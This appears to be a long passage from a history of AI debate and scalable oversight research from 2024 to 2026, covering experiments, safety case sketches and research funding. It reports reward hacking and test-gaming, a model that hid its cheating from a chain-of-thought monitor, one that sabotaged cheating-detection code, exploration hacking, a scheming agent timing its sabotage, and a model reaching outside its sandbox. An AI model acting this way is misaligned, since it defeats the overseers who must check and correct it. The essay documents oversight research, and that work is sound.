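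Debate did better at exposing a strong model's own mistakes. In another version of the experiment, the strong model chose which answer to defend. On the text questions where nothing was hidden from the judge, it chose correctly 84% of the time, so a judge who always agreed with it would score 84% without correcting any errors. Judges in consultancy, where the model had no opponent, behaved somewhat like this and were about as easily convinced by wrong choices as by right ones. In debate, judges caught many more of the model's wrong choices, but also rejected more of its right ones. That is probably a good trade for training, because a system rewarded for its mistakes will learn to repeat them.

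The researchers also read 24 debates that the strongest judge got wrong. Twelve were logic puzzles, and in 11 of those the judge made a logical error. The honest debater had often pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument, but the judge did not take this into account. In six of the other twelve debates, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater chose the reading that suited its case, which had also happened in the physics debates at OpenAI.

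Kenton and colleagues prompted existing models to debate, without training them for it. Those models had already been trained to be honest, which may have made them bad at lying. The judges' accuracy barely changed when debates had more rounds or when a model chose the most persuasive of four drafts. The researchers considered both results mildly discouraging, because picking the best draft is a rough substitute for training. Stronger debaters did make judges slightly more accurate. The judges were all language models, so the experiment did not test whether people could follow such arguments.

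### Debate in the 2025 safety plan

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from very capable AI. The plan has two lines of defence against a system that knowingly acts against its developer's wishes. The first is to train the system well, and the second is to limit the damage if training fails, by monitoring the system and restricting what it can access.

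DeepMind's first line of defence starts with amplified oversight, its term for using AI systems to help people supervise AI systems. The aim is for people to give feedback as good as they would give if they understood all of a system's reasons for an output and could reflect on it without limit. In DeepMind's example, a second AI system finds a few lines that defeat the client's purpose in a legal contract several thousand pages long, and a lawyer only has to judge those lines. This works only if the flaw fits into a few lines and the second system can find it, conditions that obfuscated arguments may not meet.

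Better feedback doesn't guarantee that a system will behave well in situations it never met in training, so the plan treats that as a separate problem. It also uses amplified oversight after training. Monitors that take little compute would check everything a system does and pass the suspicious cases to slower, more resource-intensive checks, which could include a debate.

Shah and colleagues planned to "focus our work most heavily on debate". They liked its theory, which they could study before superhuman systems existed, and were more hopeful about improving people's judgements than about controlling how a model generalizes from poor judgements. Irving had similar doubts about generalization, though Shah and his colleagues may well have reached theirs independently. Recursive reward modeling got only a few sentences, even though Legg, one of its co-authors, had helped write the plan. Shah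 and his colleagues thought it would be hard to decide which simpler problems to train its assistants on.

The DeepMind researchers also contrasted their approach with OpenAI's focus on automating alignment research. They were willing to automate research where they could to speed it up, but automation was not their main goal. The companies' 2022 plans had differed in much the same way, so DeepMind's preference for debate had lasted at least sixteen months after Irving left.

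According to the plan, debate is hard to test. It adds nothing on tasks simple enough for ordinary RLHF to handle, and on tasks that are too complex, current models argue too badly for the training to get started.

### Arguments that can survive a mistake

Some of DeepMind's later theory came from continued work with Irving at AISI. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how little of a debate a judge needs to read. Their method breaks a calculation into simple yes-or-no steps. Alice writes down the result of every step, Bob points to one that he says is wrong, and the judge checks it against the two results it depends on. For a calculation with s steps, the judge reads at most

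$$\log_2(s) + 3$$

bits, or yes-or-no symbols. With about a million steps, that is 23 bits: 20 to say where Bob is pointing and three to check the step. As in the 2018 theorem, the debaters have unlimited ability, so Bob always finds the mistake.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, dealt with the more realistic case in which he can't. Brown-Cohen was the only one of the four authors at DeepMind, and the others were at American universities. In their example, Alice says that a statistical assumption is justified because most of the published papers support it, and that two-thirds of them do. If she is wrong about the majority, then at least a sixth of all the papers must be ones that she falsely counts as support. Bob picks one of her supporting papers at random, and his chance of catching a false claim is at least

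$$\frac{1/6}{2/3} = \frac{1}{4}$$

Bob doesn't need to know in advance which claims are false. But if Alice says that 50 of 99 papers support her, a single false claim would overturn her majority, and Bob might have to check all 50. The protocol therefore lets Bob win by showing that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in individual claims, so Alice has to find an argument that would still hold if a few of them were wrong.

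If a paper is itself too hard to judge, Alice breaks that claim down too. Suppose there are three levels and Bob has a one-in-four chance of picking a false claim at each. He reaches a false claim that a person can check about once in 64 debates, so 147 debates give him a 90% chance of exposing her. With 99 claims at every level, a person would otherwise have to check 970,299 claims. But each further level requires about four times as many debates.

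The new protocol doesn't solve the problem for the engineer, whose program is unsafe if even one of its 1,024 functions contains a back door. If Alice claims all at once that every function is safe, her argument is as sensitive as possible. If she instead splits the program in half ten times, no single split looks very sensitive, but Bob again has only a one-in-1,024 chance of reaching the bad function. The protocol makes good use of the robust arguments that Barnes and Christiano thought people could trust, but someone still has to find such an argument.

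The protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) guarantees honesty only on average over many questions. Li and colleagues improved on it with a protocol that covers the same class of problems and makes honesty the best strategy on every question. They also proved that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgement as a black box, using people's verdicts but no information about how they reach them.

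DeepMind was therefore still studying debate in October 2026, though it is less clear whether the company was training models to debate. In their team's July 2026 summary, Shah and Farquhar wrote that they now concentrated more on getting safety work into production, and the first highlight they listed was about norms for models' written reasoning. Shah had told Wiblin in December 2025 that deciding what safety work to do was easier than getting it done among a company's competing constraints.

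Li and colleagues' *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a frontier company using scalable oversight protocols such as debate in production. The closest example it mentions is a 2025 system for mathematical reasoning, by Shao and co-authors, in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that training models through debate made them less likely to exploit flaws in feedback from an AI judge. It left for later work the "fuzzy" tasks that no program can score, where developers need oversight most.

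### Rishub Jain and the human raters

DeepMind also studied human raters. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people check the facts in AI-written text. Using the AI rater's confidence to combine its ratings with people's worked better than relying on either alone. People also became more accurate with an AI assistant, but they trusted it too much when they saw its explanation, verdict and confidence. Showing them only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust.

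Rishub Jain, who led this work with Sophie Bridgers, was also a core contributor to the 2025 safety plan. In 2026 he and a colleague left DeepMind to found Sampura Research, a nonprofit in London, with about $11 million in funding, part of it only pledged. They said they wanted to pursue the research at a scale they couldn't manage inside a larger lab. Their first aim was to build better judges, meaning people, AI systems or combinations of the two that assess how another AI system has behaved.

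Sampura's first large study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), found that combining human and AI judgement is harder than the DeepMind results had suggested. The researchers collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, including whether a model was lying and whether an AI agent's plan was dangerous. One senior author was from AISI and another from Resolution.

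Groups of three people, deciding by vote, were right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right 65.3% of the time. They made different mistakes, though. On 12.7% of the questions the people were right and Sonnet was wrong, so a perfect referee who always knew which of them to believe would score

$$65.3\% + 12.7\% = 78.0\%$$

No real rule for choosing between the human answer and the AI answer came close to a perfect one. The researchers tested several rules on 260 combinations of questions, confidence measures and raters. Even when they kept the rule that did best on the test questions for each combination, the average result was 0.3 percentage points below that of the human or the AI alone, whichever was better.

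Help from the AI created a different problem by leading raters to repeat more of its mistakes. In one version, raters saw up to three answers from Sonnet, with reasons, in random order. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7%, but on questions that Sonnet got wrong when it worked alone, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. They improved mainly on questions that Sonnet already got right. In one set of questions about deception, when Sonnet's top-ranked answer was wrong but another of its suggestions was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time.

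In a second version, Gemini split each question into parts and was supposed to leave the uncertain ones to raters. On one set of questions, it filled in 96% of the parts itself, so raters mostly reviewed its answers. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but accuracy on questions that Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't show that the help caused the differences. But the pattern fits Jain's earlier finding that people lean too heavily on an AI system's verdict. It also gives some reason to prefer assistants that criticise an answer over assistants that supply one. The critiques in OpenAI's 2022 experiment helped raters find more flaws, although that task was easier.

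### Critics and monitors at OpenAI

OpenAI returned to critiques in 2024, this time of computer code. Nat McAleese and colleagues published *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* in June, the month after Leike left. Their critics learned through RLHF, whereas the 2022 critics had learned by imitating people. Shah and colleagues note that raters who used the new critics caught more bugs in model-written code than raters who worked alone. This is probably the experiment in this history that comes closest to the engineer's problem.

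McAleese, Maja Trebacz and Leike, three of the six authors, had come from DeepMind. McAleese and Trebacz had been on Irving's team there and had worked with him on GopherCite and Sparrow. They were now helping to develop a method that Leike's team at OpenAI had begun.

A second paper, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, came out in July. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues, again including Leike and McAleese, trained a model to write solutions to school maths problems that a much smaller model could check. In its honest role, the larger model earned reward for correct solutions that convinced the checker, and in its deceptive role it earned reward for wrong solutions that did. The researchers kept retraining the checker to tell the two apart. As training went on, people working under time pressure judged the honest solutions more accurately, even though only the small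 model had served as a checker in training. They also missed more of the mistakes in the deceptive solutions.

Like a debate, the game has an honest side and a dishonest side, but neither responds to the other, so nobody shows the checker the trick in a misleading solution. The method teaches a model to write solutions that are easier to check. This would help the engineer if her program came with a clear explanation, but if that explanation were false, no opponent would challenge it.

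By 2025 OpenAI was putting more emphasis on reading a reasoning model's "chain of thought", the text in which it works through a problem before answering. In *Monitoring reasoning models for misbehavior and the risks of promoting obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had a weaker model read a stronger one's chain of thought and flag cheating on programming tasks. The stronger model sometimes wrote that it planned to make the tests pass without solving the problem, which made the cheating easy to catch.

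The researchers then used the monitor in training, so that the model lost reward for writing such plans. When this pressure was too strong, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it. Baker and colleagues recommended against putting strong pressure on the chain of thought, and Shah and colleagues gave a similar warning in DeepMind's plan a month later. Monitoring the chain of thought can show a developer what a model is doing, but it is a poor substitute for the training signal that debate and recursive reward modeling are meant to supply.

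By August 2026, OpenAI's most urgent public commitments were about containing its models. After an unreleased model reached outside systems during internal cyber testing, the company tightened its sandboxes, network access and permissions, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which it restarted on 28 August. In September it called for safety cases before frontier training runs. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

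Scalable oversight could supply part of a safety case. Shah and colleagues describe several kinds. A developer might argue that a system is too weak to cause severe harm, that people and monitors would catch it if it tried, or that training gave it the right incentives. Debate would be most useful for the third argument, which is also the hardest to make before a training run, when there is no finished system to examine. *Comprehension Audits* reports that nobody has yet demonstrated a safety case showing that controls such as monitoring are enough to make it safe to deploy a powerful, possibly misaligned system.

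OpenAI's published work gives no clear sign that the company was still training models to debate or studying debate by late 2026. It had kept the part of debate in which a model criticises someone else's work. It also supports outside research through AISI's Alignment Project.

### Leike's programme at Anthropic

When Leike joined Anthropic in May 2024, he said his new team would work on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization and automated alignment research. These had been the Superalignment team's main subjects, so in his case the research programme moved with him.

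Anthropic was researching debate before Leike joined, so he can't have introduced it there, and it wasn't one of the three subjects he named. In 2023, Ansh Radhakrishnan published an update on the company's debate research, which Kenton and colleagues cite as some of the closest work to their own. The update reported promising results from training debaters through reinforcement learning and teaching a judge to assess them, on reading questions where the judge couldn't see the text.

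The weak-to-strong work continued with some of the same people. Leike and Collin Burns, the first author of OpenAI's 2023 paper, contributed to *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had a model label the examples itself, instead of training it on a weak supervisor's labels. They searched for a set of labels in which the model could predict each one from the others. On tests of maths, truthfulness and helpfulness, training on these labels worked about as well as training on the correct ones.

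If that held for harder tasks, the engineer might not need to label any code. But labels can be consistent without being true. Shah and colleagues discuss this weakness in an earlier method by Burns that also looked for consistency inside a model. DeepMind researchers had shown that Burns's method could pick up whatever feature of the data stood out most, even if it had nothing to do with truth. The engineer might get perfectly consistent labels that sorted her programs by coding style.

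In a 2025 Anthropic paper, *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues let a model learn to cheat on programming tasks taken from the company's own training. The model then began to misbehave in other ways. When the researchers asked it to help write code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Li and colleagues use the paper to show the harm that poor supervision can cause.

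MacDiarmid and colleagues then gave the model ordinary safety training on chat conversations. Afterwards it behaved well in chats but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. This looks a lot like Irving's story about the racist poems, but the model was much more capable and the researchers measured its behaviour. They had taught the model about ways to cheat, so the 12% isn't an estimate of the rate in released models.

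Leike nevertheless wrote in 2026 that alignment wasn't solved but increasingly looked solvable. His programme still depends on models generalizing well from supervision that people can provide, and on AI systems doing alignment research that people can check. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a new result from training debaters in 2026, so there is little public evidence that it was still pursuing debate by then.

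## 2024 to 2026: debate research inside the UK government

When Irving started at AISI in April 2024, he expected to advise on policy, not work on debate. Most of the technical staff were then testing what AI models could do and how well their safeguards held up. In May 2025, he and three colleagues published a detailed plan that relied on debate to argue that a slightly superhuman AI system was safe.

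### Irving's reasons for joining

Later in 2024, Irving explained the move in *Why I joined AISI*. He thought safety research was too slow compared with progress in AI. Every technical approach still had to reach important conceptual or experimental milestones before anyone could rely on it, and researchers had known about many of the problems for years. He expected researchers to find good solutions given enough time, but he wasn't sure they would have it.

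He also thought too few people were working on coordination. In his view, most people at AI companies meant well, but competition kept pushing them to choose speed over caution, and governments could help the companies agree on safer choices. Senior researchers who did technical work close to policy were even scarcer than those in company safety teams. He asked many people for advice before deciding, and all but one thought AISI was the better choice.

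His other, more personal reason was that safety work inside a company also speeds up AI. He had mostly accepted this worry when Filan raised it in 2022. He still believed that the benefits outweighed the harm in many cases, but he found the tradeoff uncomfortable day to day. Working at AISI was a relief because he was confident that it did good overall.

None of the three reasons concerns debate. The essay ends with an appeal for job applicants, so it was partly a recruitment notice. Irving repeated the first two reasons when he announced his departure in 2026, in a post that also advertised for his replacement.

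He had expected to set technical safety research aside when he left DeepMind, because he thought most of the safety work he wanted to do belonged in a company, with its frontier models and scale. In *Reflections on AISI* he called that view "a bad take". He wrote that people who work at a company easily come to see the research that suits it best as the part that matters. He blamed this partly on groupthink, and thought it led company safety teams to choose from a fairly narrow range of strategies.

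At first he spent roughly 80% of his advisory time on safety cases and 20% on everything else, from the statistics of model testing to forecasts of AI progress. By the end he spent about 20% on alignment and 80% on broad advice across the institute. The institute's alignment research was growing in the same period, so other people must have done much of it.

### How safety cases led back to debate

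Before he accepted the job, Irving asked what he would work on, since other people were already testing models. Somebody replied, "What do you think?", and he filled a whiteboard with topics. By late 2024 he was spending most of his time on one of them, safety cases for loss of control, which is the danger that an AI system acts against people's wishes and they can't stop it.

Safety cases come from industries where failures can kill people, and Britain's Ministry of Defence had long used them. In March 2024 Joshua Clymer, David Krueger and two co-authors set out how an AI developer might write one. They expected developers to argue first that a system was too weak to do serious harm, later that outside controls would contain it, and eventually that the system itself could be trusted. Krueger had helped to set up AISI, so the institute had a link to this work before Irving arrived.

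Irving and his colleagues started a Safety Case Team soon after he joined. Its members and their collaborators wrote "sketches", which set out the argument a developer might make in an imagined situation and mark the missing evidence. A 2024 sketch covered systems too weak to carry out serious cyberattacks, and a 2025 sketch covered outside controls. For the next one, they needed a reason to trust a system that could cause great harm and perhaps fool the people checking it. Such a reason has to come largely from how developers trained the system, and Irving had been working on a training method of this kind since 2017.

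AISI later split the team into several because the risks required different kinds of work. Companies already had safeguards against people using models to make biological weapons, so AISI's staff could try to break them. No company had controls against a model that disobeyed instructions when AISI began studying them, so its researchers built mock defences and then attacked them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitors for this. There was even less to test for alignment, so the researchers started with a written argument.

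*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises this use of safety cases, arguing that AI researchers have borrowed the name and rationale but moved away from established practice. Engineers in older industries use a safety case throughout a system's life to find hazards and reduce them. The AI versions mostly justify deploying a finished system, and add monitoring afterwards. The criticism applies less well to the debate sketch, which sets requirements for how a developer trains the system and keeps training it in use. But the sketch does start with a system somebody wants to deploy, and works backwards to the evidence that would make deployment acceptable.

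### The debate safety case

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), by Buhl, Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Irving, all of whom worked at AISI, considers a hypothetical company that uses a slightly superhuman AI agent to do its AI research. The paper focuses mainly on the risk that the agent sabotages the research, for instance by faking results.

The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. The company sends in a question, and the agent has perhaps 12 hours to do work that would take a person a week or two and send back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. A second copy of the system advises the staff but can't run code. This setup is close to the automated alignment researcher that Leike's team had planned at OpenAI, and it uses debate to supervise the agent.

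Two copies of a model first learn to debate, with a human or simulated human judge. Training continues while the agent works, and the debates then cover its individual actions as well as its answers. Several separate debates then check the finished paper more thoroughly, and the company uses it only if it passes all of them. Repeating the debate should catch a mistake that got through once by luck, but a flaw that depends on a blind spot in the judges would probably get through every time.

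The safety argument consists of four main claims. Some parts would rest on a mathematical proof and others on measurements, but two had no supporting evidence even in outline:

| Claim | What would support it |
|---|---|
| 1. The system has learned to debate well | |
| Good debaters exist that need only realistic computing power | Theory: a proof |
| Training has settled down | Measurement: further training brings little improvement |
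| It has settled on the best strategies, and neither model held back | Mostly hope: no known method can guarantee it |
| 2. A system that debates well is mostly correct | |
| A short debate gives the same answer as an exhaustive one | Theory: a proof |
| People judge the final questions well enough | Experiment: trial debates on questions with known answers |
| Small errors don't change the result | Hope: the authors left the evidence blank |
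| 3. The system stays mostly correct in use | Engineering: continued training, correctly set up |
| 4. A few mistakes can't cause a disaster | Threat modelling and a calculation |

The third line under claim 1 is about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy that would earn a high reward, so that training can't reinforce it. Suppose Bob could win by revealing a trick that both models want to hide from people. If he never reveals it, training can't reward him for doing so, and the debates settle into a pattern that only looks like good play. One possible test is to keep Alice fixed, train Bob further and see whether he starts to beat her. Buhl and colleagues listed several such ideas, but said they didn't know how to get a robust guarantee and called this a major gap. Their reason for treating exploration hacking as the main obstacle was "mostly a hunch", and they left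 the evidence for it blank too.

Buhl and colleagues argued for Claim 2 indirectly because nobody can check a superhuman system's answers directly. They imagined an exhaustive debate, in which judges consider every branch of the tree of arguments. Such a debate would be too large to run, but they assumed that it would usually reach the right answer. If a proof shows that a short debate gives the same answer, the short debate should usually be right too.

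They also gave reasons to doubt that assumption. An experienced researcher may know that a project is going nowhere without being able to say why, and a debate can't draw on that knowledge. A dishonest debater can also define a word differently in different parts of an argument, and the judges may never notice because they see only the final small questions. This is the iceberg trick from OpenAI's physics debates. OpenAI's answer to it was cross-examination, which the newer protocol that the AISI researchers planned to use doesn't have.

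The human judges are another weak point. Random mistakes should cancel out during training, but the system will learn a mistake that most people share. Buhl and colleagues expected this to be one of the hardest parts of the case. People made many mistakes in Sampura's later study, which supports that expectation, though the questions at the end of a debate should be narrower than the ones in that study.

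Claim 4 relies on the agent needing many bad actions to do serious damage. Suppose a run takes 1,000 actions, one action in 1,000 is bad, and a successful sabotage needs ten bad ones. If the mistakes are independent, ten will occur in roughly one run in nine million. But a scheming agent could behave perfectly in nine runs and take all ten bad actions in the tenth, with the same average error rate. Resetting the data centre wouldn't prevent this, because the agent could choose at random which runs to sabotage. The company would then depend on the final check of the paper.

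The argument doesn't cover situations where a single bad action could be catastrophic, and Buhl and colleagues thought the most dangerous systems would probably create such situations. They hoped a careful company could still use the method on an early system, which could then help with alignment research before more dangerous ones arrived. They concluded that the overall argument was "not strong with current techniques". Previous sketches had relied mainly on tests of models. This was the first whose central evidence was theory about a training method, so its success depended heavily on a debate protocol that was still unpublished.

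### Prover-estimator debate

The protocol came out the following month in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras. In the older debates, Bob had to find the flaw in Alice's argument. He couldn't do this with an obfuscated argument, so he lost even when he was sure a flaw existed. In the new protocol, Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each one is to be true.

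Suppose the engineer's program has four files and one contains a back door. Alice and Bob can both tell from experience that something is wrong, but neither knows which file is bad. Under the old rules, Alice says all four are safe, Bob has to choose one for the engineer to read, and Alice wins three times out of four.

Under the new rules:

1. Alice says that the program is safe. Bob gives his own estimate, which here is a 0% chance.
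2. Alice breaks her claim into four, one for each file.
3. Bob gives each file a 75% chance of being safe, and says that exactly one of them isn't.
4. Alice picks a file and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low. Here she says it is too low.
5. The engineer reads that file. If it is safe, Alice gains 0.25 points, the gap between Bob's 75% and the truth. If it contains the back door, she loses 0.75. Bob's score is always the opposite of hers.

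Alice can only guess which file to pick, so her average score is

$$\tfrac{3}{4} \times 0.25 - \tfrac{1}{4} \times 0.75 = 0$$

She still wins most debates, but her occasional loss cancels all her gains. She also gets a small bonus when her opening answer agrees with Bob's estimate, so she would have done better to admit the program was unsafe.

If the program is clean and Bob gives the same estimates anyway, every file Alice picks is safe, and she gains 0.25 points each time. Bob therefore loses points for false doubt. The engineer hears the same things and may read the same safe file whether or not the program is clean. Barnes and Christiano had been unable to solve this problem. She still can't tell the two cases apart from one debate, but the scores differ over many debates, and the models learn from the scores.

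Bob might also contradict himself, saying first that the program is certainly unsafe and then that every file is certainly safe. The protocol compares his estimates from one round to the next, and Alice earns points if she correctly says which way they disagree. In a longer debate, she then breaks the disputed claim into smaller ones, and she and Bob repeat the steps until the claims are simple enough for a person to judge. Later rounds count for more, so that when an honest Alice catches Bob, she wins back whatever she lost earlier.

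### Arguments that depend on every detail

If the program has 1,024 functions instead of four files, Bob can give each function a 99.9% chance of being safe, and an honest Alice gains only about a thousandth of a point per debate. It would take on the order of a thousand debates to distinguish her from a liar whose program has one hidden back door. The engineer reads one function per debate, so this would take about as much reading as checking the whole program.

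The protocol therefore needs Alice to find a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion doesn't depend too much on any particular part. Suppose that each small claim has at most a chance ε of being wrong. An argument is stable to degree ρ if

$$P(\text{conclusion changes}) \le \rho \times \varepsilon$$

For example, Alice might use nine tests to show that a payment function works. If her conclusion needs all nine tests to be good evidence, ρ is 9, and a 1% doubt about each could add up to a 9% doubt about the conclusion. If any five good tests are enough, ρ is 9/5, or 1.8, and the same doubts add up to at most 1.8%. A careful programmer would want to defend code in roughly the second way, with enough overlapping tests that no single one is decisive.

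The main theorem says how much Alice can earn. If she breaks her argument down through d levels, Bob can keep her average score to

$$\text{score} \le \frac{\text{share of questions she answers correctly}}{\rho^{\,d+1}} + \eta$$

where η is a small margin that shrinks as Bob uses more computing power. An honest Alice with a stable argument can count on earning at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average. So if she gives the right answer only 60% of the time, Bob can hold her to about 60% of what honesty would have guaranteed, plus the margin. Developers could also tell from her score whether the training had worked.

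For three levels, that guaranteed score is about 0.095 points if ρ is 1.8, but only 0.00015 if ρ is 9. Bob's margin has to be smaller than that score to be useful, and halving the margin takes him about four times as much computing. If no stable argument exists, the protocol rejects Alice's claim even when it is true. It is designed to err on the side of safety, but it won't be much help if it rejects too many true claims.

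Each additional claim in a round also multiplies the proof's estimate of Bob's work by about eight, because he has to consider every combination of true and false claims. The factor is 4,096 for four claims and about 134 million for nine. Alice's nine tests make her argument more stable but could make Bob's work impractical, unless she can organise them into smaller groups without making the argument less stable.

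The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but it doesn't give developers a way to build him. It constructs him by correcting his estimates whenever Alice can tell them from the truth, which requires already knowing the truth. Real training would have to find him by trial and error, and the paper leaves that experiment to others. Speaking to 80,000 Hours about obfuscated arguments in August 2026, Irving said, "We don't have a good solution to this problem."

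### A corrected proof and a shared project

The first version of the paper had a mistake in its main theorem, which defined stability using conditional probabilities (the chance that one claim is true given what is known about others) instead of the overall probability of each claim. Lijie Chen of UC Berkeley and Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun of UT Austin found and fixed the mistake, and are listed as co-authors on the July 2026 version. The debate safety case had relied on this protocol for part of its theory. The fix is reassuring about the protocol, but the error shows that a safety case can be wrong even when it includes a proof.

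Brown-Cohen and Piliouras were at Google DeepMind, and Irving had done his share of the work at AISI. The three had also written the 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate, when they all worked at DeepMind. DeepMind therefore remained involved in the research after Irving left, and largely the same people were doing it. Barnes, who had first run into obfuscated arguments and was by then at METR, commented on the safety case and asked hard questions about the stability requirement, for which the three thanked her.

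The safety case had no DeepMind authors, though Brown-Cohen was among those who commented on it. AISI's contribution was to connect the theory to the decision about whether a company should use a particular system.

### Turning gaps into research problems

Benjamin Hilton, who had worked at the Treasury and the Cabinet Office, became AISI's head of alignment. His team assumed that no known technical method would be reliable for systems beyond AGI. It planned to take a promising approach, sketch a safety case for it, and turn each gap in the case into a well-defined problem that specialists in an existing field could work on without first becoming experts in AI safety.

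The debate sketch supplied much of the first list. It called for better protocols, experiments beyond the usual reading questions, ways to detect exploration hacking, methods for settings where one mistake could be catastrophic, and research into how far honest answers would lead to safe actions. These problems formed the basis of the alignment section of AISI's May 2025 research agenda.

Human error is one example of how this could work. People may answer a small share of questions wrongly, without anyone knowing which ones. Irving suggested designing a protocol that checks whether that share of errors could have changed the outcome and, if so, reports that it is uncertain. A theorist can study such a protocol without a language model or human raters, but still has to assume how often people are wrong, and only experiments could supply that figure.

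As well as debate, the team studied the plan to have AI agents do alignment research. Pfau and his co-authors treated this as a scalable oversight problem, because the agents' mistakes will become harder for people to notice as the agents improve.

### The Alignment Project

AISI's own staff couldn't work on all of these problems, so it set up a fund for outside researchers. AISI's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (30 July 2025) put the fund at over £15 million. Researchers could get up to £1 million per project, and Amazon Web Services provided £5 million in cloud computing credits, according to Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025). Anthropic, research councils and charities were also among the first backers.

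The £15 million was a lot of money for the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder of such work and Transformer's own main funder, had spent around $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects the year before. The British fund was worth about $20 million, though its grants would pay for work over more than one year.

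Researchers had six weeks to apply, and AISI scheduled one week to sort through the first applications, according to the dates in its *How to apply*. AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It invited 101 applicants to write full proposals and announced 60 grants in February 2026, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The projects were in eight countries, and total funding had risen to over £27 million, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. That would average about £450,000 per project if all of it went to the first 60.

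OpenAI gave £5.6 million, nearly half of the new money. It said in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its own researchers concentrate on work that needs frontier models and a lot of computing, and that outsiders should explore ideas that might matter if today's main methods fail. It named computational complexity theory as one of the subjects the fund would support, and said it had no influence over which projects won. Glaese spoke for OpenAI about the gift, so she and Irving, former colleagues at DeepMind, were now on opposite sides of a grant.

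Google isn't on the government's list of funders, although its researchers were still publishing more on debate than those at OpenAI or Anthropic. But Sydney Levine, a Google DeepMind scientist, sat on the advisory board.

Debate was one of many subjects. AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* names it among the oversight methods that applicants could test, and many of the fund's suggested questions about alignment concerned debate or scalable oversight. The team said this reflected what its members had worked on so far, not what they thought was most important. *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* says the team had deliberately chosen areas that other safety researchers underrated.

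None of the three projects that AISI highlighted in February was about debate. The closest was from LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which proposed a system in which one part suggests hypotheses and another checks them. Bengio was also on the fund's advisory board, though outside reviewers and a separate panel assessed the full proposals. Of the other two projects, one applied economics to the rules around AI systems and the other applied physics to how the systems are trained. A fourth grant went to the ELLIS Institute in Germany to study whether models can tell when someone is testing them. These four grants, out of 60, aren't enough to show how much of the money went to debate or complexity theory, but they show that the fund had grown well beyond Irving's original interest.

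The advisory board included two theoretical computer scientists, Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln. Lincoln wrote in a statement for AISI that provable guarantees are the right goal when a solution has to hold up under optimisation, where a system in training will exploit any weakness it can find. Irving told 80,000 Hours that AI companies did hardly any theory because decades of machine learning had taught them to trust experiments.

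### What government could add

AISI could use this research where a university group would have trouble doing so. In Irving's first days there, officials asked him to check the technical wording of the Seoul Commitments, safety promises that AI companies made at a summit in South Korea in May 2024. By 2025 Google DeepMind had promised to write safety cases for future systems that passed certain levels of capability, and Anthropic and OpenAI had promised similar documents. It helps to have people outside the companies who have tried to write such an argument and know where it fails. AISI could also collect money from competing companies and let independent reviewers choose the projects.

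But a government body is poorly placed to fill the biggest gap in the debate safety case. Buhl and colleagues strongly expected that ruling out exploration hacking would require new methods for examining a model from the inside, and someone would also have to train strong models to debate until they stopped improving. Irving said that full access to a frontier model's inner workings and full-scale reinforcement learning were the two things easiest to get inside a company. AISI could describe the experiment and pay for smaller versions, but a company would probably have to run the full-scale version.

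The prover-estimator paper came from AISI, DeepMind and two universities, and the theoretical work needed time and mathematical skill far more than official access. Irving acknowledged in *Reflections on AISI* that some of the institute's work was good because it came from the government, and some simply because AISI was an independent organisation full of talented people.

Irving found AISI less bureaucratic than DeepMind when he joined, mostly because it was small, and only somewhat more bureaucratic as it grew. Hiring was a bigger problem. AISI could attract talented people early in their careers much more easily than senior researchers, so it had few obvious replacements for someone like him.

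Funding was also less certain than it had seemed in February 2026, when the government said that a second round of grants would open that summer. By August, AISI said on its page *The Alignment Project* that applications were closed and that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. It also said that the first round had awarded over £27 million, so the fund may have spent all its money. By then Irving had left for a new nonprofit, and at least one other debate researcher has also left AISI.

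## 2026: the debate researchers leave for a nonprofit

In May 2026 Irving announced he would leave AISI and move back to the San Francisco Bay Area. He gave family reasons in *Reflections on AISI*, and later told 80,000 Hours that it was better for his partner to be in the US. There is no sign that he left over a disagreement; he called AISI his favourite job so far and planned to stay on as an adviser.

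Irving's family reasons explain his own departure, but not why colleagues left with him. In June he launched the nonprofit Sequent with Jacob Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts, two colleagues from AISI's alignment team, and four people from Timaeus, an organisation that studies how neural networks learn. Other researchers from both groups joined them. With Irving and Pfau, AISI lost two of the four researchers who wrote the debate safety case.

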